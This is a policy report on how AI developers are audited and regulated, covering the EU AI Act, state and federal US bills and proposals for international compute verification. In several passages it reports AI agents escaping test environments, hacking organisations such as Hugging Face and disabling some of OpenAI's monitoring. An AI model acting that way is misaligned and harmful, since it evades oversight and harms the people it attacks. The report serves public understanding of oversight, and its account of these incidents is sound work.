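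### What the European Commission can now do

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

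If the Commission suspects a problem, it has several powers:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to provide access, which can include source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
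4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access is itself grounds for a fine.

The Commission still relies on outsiders for much of the expertise. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a dangerous model, and in 2025 the Commission's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

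### When the EU expects an outside evaluation

The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

With two exceptions, that chapter requires a developer to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests.

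The first covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. Suppose a developer slightly updates a model that outsiders tested six months earlier. If the developer can show that the updated model is no better at helping with biological weapons, it doesn't need another outside test for that risk. It might still need one for hacking if the update made the model a better programmer. This is a sensible way to save evaluators' scarce time, but it relies on the developer's own comparison.

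The second exception applies if the developer looks early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that relies on this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, searches could fail often. A developer could also make failure more likely by offering too little time or access for any serious evaluator to accept.

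Developers appoint the evaluators, and the Code has no pooled fund to pay them. Their reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. But the Code also helps evaluators whom the developer hasn't hired. After release, signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, including a variant with the fewest safeguards. A small non-profit could use this access to find out what a model can do.

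### The Commission's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The first real test of these powers concerns the incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel on 9 October 2026. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies replied on 24 November.

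The Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though this could slip to January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has only sent requests for information and is studying the answers.

The companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, but not during testing. If a court rejected that reading, the Commission would have much less power over models that developers use only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

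OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with American state laws, which may be badly suited to such incidents.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, shows why. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and gives all frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so that part of the definition would not have covered it. However, another part covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls.

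California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal models every three months, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Two California laws from September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. SB 813 lets the state license verifiers, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. Mondaq reports that an auditor can't review its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

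In his order of 18 September, Governor Newsom also asked experts to consider stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) says these include having verifiers check developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and repeatedly test an emergency off-switch for frontier models. The order also proposes widening the definition of an incident to cover cases like the Hugging Face attack.

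New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require an outside audit either. Developers must publish their frameworks and reports on new models, and report incidents within 72 hours. The act also creates a state office to oversee large developers. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new centre at Binghamton University, a public university, will evaluate models and help the state office review the frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding, so New York may be able to get independent evaluations without developers paying for them.

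Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when it became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

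The auditor sees the unredacted documents. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. The audit is therefore a compliance review, which a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

### Who protects an employee who speaks up

California lets employees who work on serious AI risks sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can deal with the problem. This part of the law doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, although the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals was about contact with such organisations.

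Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who used it, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but most staff at the leading developers work in the United States.

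If auditors depend on employees to tell them where to look, the law should protect employees who talk to them. A legislature could limit this protection to conversations with licensed or registered auditors, who would already have a duty to protect trade secrets.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

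Bonta based the case on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

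Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 incidents during testing in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, a number the company itself gave his office. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties for the two defendants would total only $400,000. A court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misled customers, but the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

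The number of incidents also shows what a state investigation can add. OpenAI had set the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation, but Bonta's office, which served the company with an investigative subpoena in October, could ask about much more. It could then publish the answer in a complaint without giving OpenAI the kind of redaction right that outside assessors accept.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson cites the technical and independent reports published since the attack as evidence of the company's openness. That is a fair point. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had disabled some of its monitoring, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less.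 No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

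The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the frameworks and safeguards are good enough. The table compares these requirements with a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

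| | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The largest developers |
| Who checks | An auditor with expertise in frontier models | A verifier with a government licence | An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department |
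| Who hires and pays | The developer; payment can't depend on the result | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules that the government would write | The developer may pay, but payment can't depend on the result |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report; officials can have redactions reviewed | The developer's safety plans and its reports on new models |
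| What the developer risks | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same fines, and emergency suspension of a model | A federal judge could suspend a model |

The FRONTIER Act would make a developer's framework legally binding by treating non-compliance as a violation. It would also fix some weaknesses of today's voluntary arrangements. A verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was sufficient. The polio eradication programme's Independent Monitoring Board has never been guaranteed such a response.

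The government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had assessed proved to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This would partly offset the verifier's temptation to please the developer that pays it.

The bill's standard is weaker than it sounds because it defines an acceptable level of risk as one that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh. A developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could use this definition to justify a considerable risk of catastrophe. Two careful verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions, since there is no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risks.

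The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

If a verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the option of renewal. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Developers could challenge an order in court.

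The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protection in the bill, though members of the public could report incidents confidentially. The bill would override parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the summary, so the Illinois audits might never start.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Anthropic's draft became public in October 2026. It would let the government block a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft would protect whistleblowers, but it would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and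 incident reporting.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable". He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules, but better on auditors' access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also quotes Bullock's best argument for the weaker powers, that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger ones. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said the company would revise the draft to leave states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators.

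Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a much stronger outline on 30 November. It would require risk assessments before developers train models or use them internally, and tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Evaluators would work inside the developers' companies with access similar to that of employees, and developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. The government could block training as well as release if safeguards fell too far behind a model's abilities, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). States could go further in most areas, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

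In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but asks who would carry them out and decide whether an assessment was good enough. He also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor who checked only the SB 53 framework could miss a broken commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

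Any of these proposals would have difficulty getting enough votes in Congress to override a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports might get that much support.

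### Political control and scarce expertise

A law can apply to a developer that refuses to work with any evaluator. Courts and legislatures can hold the officials who enforce it accountable, while an evaluator such as METR answers to its own board and funders. But a government's priorities can change much faster than an evaluator's.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlasted it.

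The US government has also used its power over AI companies without a frontier safety law. In the clearest example, export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and the company restored access on 1 July (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. After that, a developer could reasonably fear that a government would use a safety finding to punish it for something else. The FRONTIER Act would give some protection through written reasons, time limits and court review.

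Government checking can be secretive too. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, so the public would have to rely on the versions that developers redact. A campaign group could ask an official to challenge a redaction but couldn't challenge it directly. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full report might describe how to steal a model.

The shortage of experts affects governments and private auditors alike. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the pseudonymous commentator amuse, reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks outside audits are not enough. In the same article, amuse warns that a handful of licensed verifiers could become a bottleneck that keeps new companies out. Under Gottheimer's approach, developers would not pay their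 own assessors, but the government would have to hire from the same small group of people as METR, Apollo Research and the developers.

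## Proposals for an international AI verification body

National laws apply only within a country's borders, and a government that restrains its own AI developers will want to know that rival countries are restraining theirs. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring governments together when AI reaches certain capabilities. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the appeal with Finland's president, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Nobody has designed the institution yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail how it could check what countries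 and companies are doing.

### What it would have to check

Most of this research starts with computer chips. A finished model is a set of files that anyone can copy, but training one takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many of the steps in making these chips can each be done by only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

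*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors check both what a country declares and what it leaves out. Iraq's hidden nuclear programme showed that checking only what a country declares is not enough. For declared work, inspectors would confirm that a model came from the data and code its developer listed, and that its safety test results are real. They would also look for unexplained computing time at known data centres, and for unreported data centres.

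An international verification body could reliably enforce a rule that doesn't ensure AI models are safe. Baker and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that proving a developer stayed below a limit on computing operations doesn't show that its model is safe.

### An agency built in stages

Belfield proposes four institutions, which governments could build up over years or decades:

1. National rules would require developers to notify their government before large training runs, secure their models and submit them to independent tests.
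2. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check compliance and help more countries to benefit from AI.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting the latest chips to countries that don't meet the agency's standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports.
4. The United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together in secure facilities.

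The chip agreement would give countries a reason to join, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country that lost its supply would soon fall behind. The joint project is a different kind of partnership from the polio programme, because its members would build AI together and somebody else would still have to check it.

Belfield's most modest suggestion is a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits. It would need no treaty and few staff. Each host government runs its own summit and hands over to the next, so nobody is responsible for following up on earlier promises. A secretariat could do this between summits, and could have asked Mistral and Zhipu every few months where their safety frameworks were. The Midas Project and METR already compare what companies have published, but a company can ignore them more easily than it can ignore an office that reports to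 governments.

The agency would also begin with published documents. Belfield then suggests checking whether a company's security has reached the level it promised, and describes this as unintrusive. That seems optimistic, since the groups that score AI companies have found that outsiders can't judge security from what companies publish. The plan has also lost part of its basis since 2024, because President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that Belfield expected to lead to national rules in the United States.

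### Counting chips and checking their work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance if either might use the full resources of a state to cheat. It proposes tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because a covert site may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading a training run across many sites.

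Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. They would need permission to enter, but no new technology. Belfield adds that a basic registry of chip sales and transfers could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

A server could eventually verify a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the answer. Frankfurt and Beijing are about 7,800 km apart, so even at the speed of light, a round trip between them would take at least 52 milliseconds. If a server in Frankfurt received the answer within five milliseconds, the chip would have to be much closer than Beijing. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could use it to answer from another computer in Frankfurt.

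Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. In "compute accounting", a data centre records every job, and inspectors rerun a random sample to see whether they get the same results. If an operator divides a year's records into 1,000 blocks and falsifies 50, inspectors who rerun 60 random blocks have a more than 95% chance of choosing at least one false block. But the operator could design false records to give matching results when rerun, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem. Both sides would also need a data centre they trusted not to leak the code.

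Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but slow links to the outside could run a model but would be little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code.

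Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others. The table combines two of these layers, interviews and whistleblower programmes, in one row. It also adds the simpler methods above, and the satellite images and public records that Baker and colleagues suggest as supplements.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is | What a non-state body could do |
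|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing or diverted chips | Could start with company reports | Compare it with trade records and company accounts |
| Inspections and cameras | Chips that are not where the owner declared | Ready if governments allow entry | Little without an invitation |
| Security features inside chips | A chip's location and activity | Needs chips that resist tampering | Help to design the features and try to defeat them |
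| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Needs development; one version might take under two years | Build and test prototypes |
| Power sensors and sample reruns | Computing time that the records don't explain | Needs trusted data centres and better tests for fakes | Research ways to catch false records |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness | Advise and support staff who come forward |
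| National intelligence | Hidden sites and programmes | Already in use | Very little |
| Satellite images and public records | Large unreported sites | Ready as a supplement | Most of the work |

Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart examine require years of development, but they conclude that verification is probably feasible for many agreements even if governments need it very soon. Inspectors with enough access can do by hand much of what the undeveloped technology would do remotely. Governments would therefore have to accept the most intrusive methods first, which would be difficult for two countries that distrust each other.

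### A limit on training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without the agency's approval. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days in a data centre with 100,000 of these chips.

Over a year, the same data centre has 876 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm how the operator used 95% of them, the remaining 44 million or so are too few for a violation, but if they can confirm only 90%, the remaining 88 million are more than enough. If the country has ten such data centres that can be used together, inspectors have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours across all of them.

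Hidden chips are an even bigger problem. Two secret sites with 5,000 chips each could complete the run in about nine and a half months. Each would need around 7 megawatts of power, too little to stand out in an industrial area.

Evidence of a breach would probably come in pieces. Shipping records might show 10,000 chips that no registered data centre holds. A power meter might show heavy chip use on days logged as idle. A sample rerun might fail to reproduce the declared result, or two engineers might give different accounts of the same month's work. If the government then refused to let inspectors investigate, the agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation.

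A non-state body could find some of this evidence. It could trace chip sales, study satellite images of the cooling equipment and power lines at a 100,000-chip site, or hear from an engineer. It could also test a released model and report that it was more capable than its declared training would suggest, though this is weak evidence because a new training method could have the same effect. Without access to the meters, logs and chips, it probably couldn't prove a breach, but it could give the agency a reason to investigate, as the exile group and the research institute did over Natanz.

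The limit would also weaken with time. Belfield says the whole plan would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less computing power, or could easily spread the training across small sites.

### What is left to outsiders

In all three proposals, governments or an agency they control decide whether a country has complied. Belfield gives outside auditors a larger role at the national level, where they could review a developer's plans before a training run and test the model before release. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on governments checking one another, but think many of their methods would also work for domestic regulation.

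Baker and colleagues propose the most work for outside organisations before any agreement exists. They call for philanthropists and government bodies to fund the verification technology that is still missing, for pilot projects with companies that volunteer, and for independent attempts to defeat each method. A research non-profit could install a monitoring device in a willing developer's data centre without waiting for a treaty, much as the NRDC did with its seismometers in Kazakhstan.

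Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing programmes to be narrow and non-public, so that staff don't expose secrets unrelated to the violation. Campaigners who received the same evidence would usually want to publish it, so outsiders might have a smaller role in handling whistleblowers than they would like.

### Agency, partnership or network

The best argument for an intergovernmental agency is that only governments can open data centres to foreign inspectors or withhold chips from a country that refuses. But an inspector who can check what a data centre is running may also be able to steal its models. A device that reads the traffic between chips would be very useful for spying, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet it and to restrict what it can send out.

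Belfield also describes chips that would stop working unless they kept receiving a signed permission. This would discourage smuggling, but whoever signed the permissions could switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action.

Companies will worry about trade secrets even if governments are satisfied. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield therefore suggests that inspectors might open only randomly chosen racks of chips, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

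China would be the hardest country to include. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to controls on chip exports, and fear of Chinese spying. Such an agency could stop its members from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it could not give the United States much assurance about China, the country it most fears falling behind.

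A partnership would include the companies that know where the chips are and the evaluators who know how to test models. But Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta both own data centres and develop models, so four of the six companies in Belfield's registry would be reporting on themselves, and an independent party would have to check their reports.

A network of civil society groups could start immediately. Like Landmine Monitor, it could publish its findings and cover countries that refuse to join. It would be much weaker in countries where researchers can't safely publish evidence against their own government. Two governments are also unlikely to limit their most important technology based on satellite images from a charity.

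Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German group AlgorithmWatch, doesn't want to wait for a global body. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants governments to enforce the EU's existing rules and laws against hacking now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This would be faster, but it wouldn't affect developers in countries that chose not to act.

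### Who would accept its authority

Belfield's chip agreement needs the active support of only a few places, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This makes it practical to enforce but hard to justify to everyone else. Belfield accepts that it could be criticised, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for allowing some countries to have a dangerous technology while forbidding it to others.

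Many poorer countries mainly want more access to AI. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). An agency known mostly for withholding chips would struggle to win these countries' support, which is one reason Belfield wants the agency to share the benefits of AI as well as police the risks.

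The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to have some control of their own. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she says her government should be able to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and that a developer whose agent hacked a Barbadian bank should have to pay. Small states would find such powers hard to use without skilled staff. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

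Local organisations could do some checks better than a central office. allAfrica reports that AI models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A university or charity whose staff speak one of these languages could use an ordinary account to test whether a model's safeguards still work in it.

### Where diplomacy stands

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. This gives civil society some seats, though members serve as individuals. UN News describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory, so it can assess whether a verification method works but can't inspect a developer. The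 panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

Political interest has grown quickly. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the appeal is not binding and sets no capability thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories.

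The American government has been openly hostile to the idea. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). But in September President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and scheduled talks on AI for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes Trump as saying that the United States would not slow down and that, since it was ahead, he was "not looking to open it up". The channel would let each government ask the other about an incident, but Trump has ruled out, for now, the access that inspectors would need.

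UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most ambitious request at the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026. He asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models.

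The framework would be much looser than an IAEA for AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on digital technology, told reporters before the summit that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres wants countries to produce comparable safety assessments without all adopting the same system, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). These assessments would help outside groups notice when one country's tests were unusually lenient, even if no international inspector could enter a data centre.

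Both funding and the major powers' support are uncertain. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the summit's final declaration was a political appeal with no firm funding. It named no donors for a proposed $3 billion fund to help countries build AI expertise, and there was no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade both governments.
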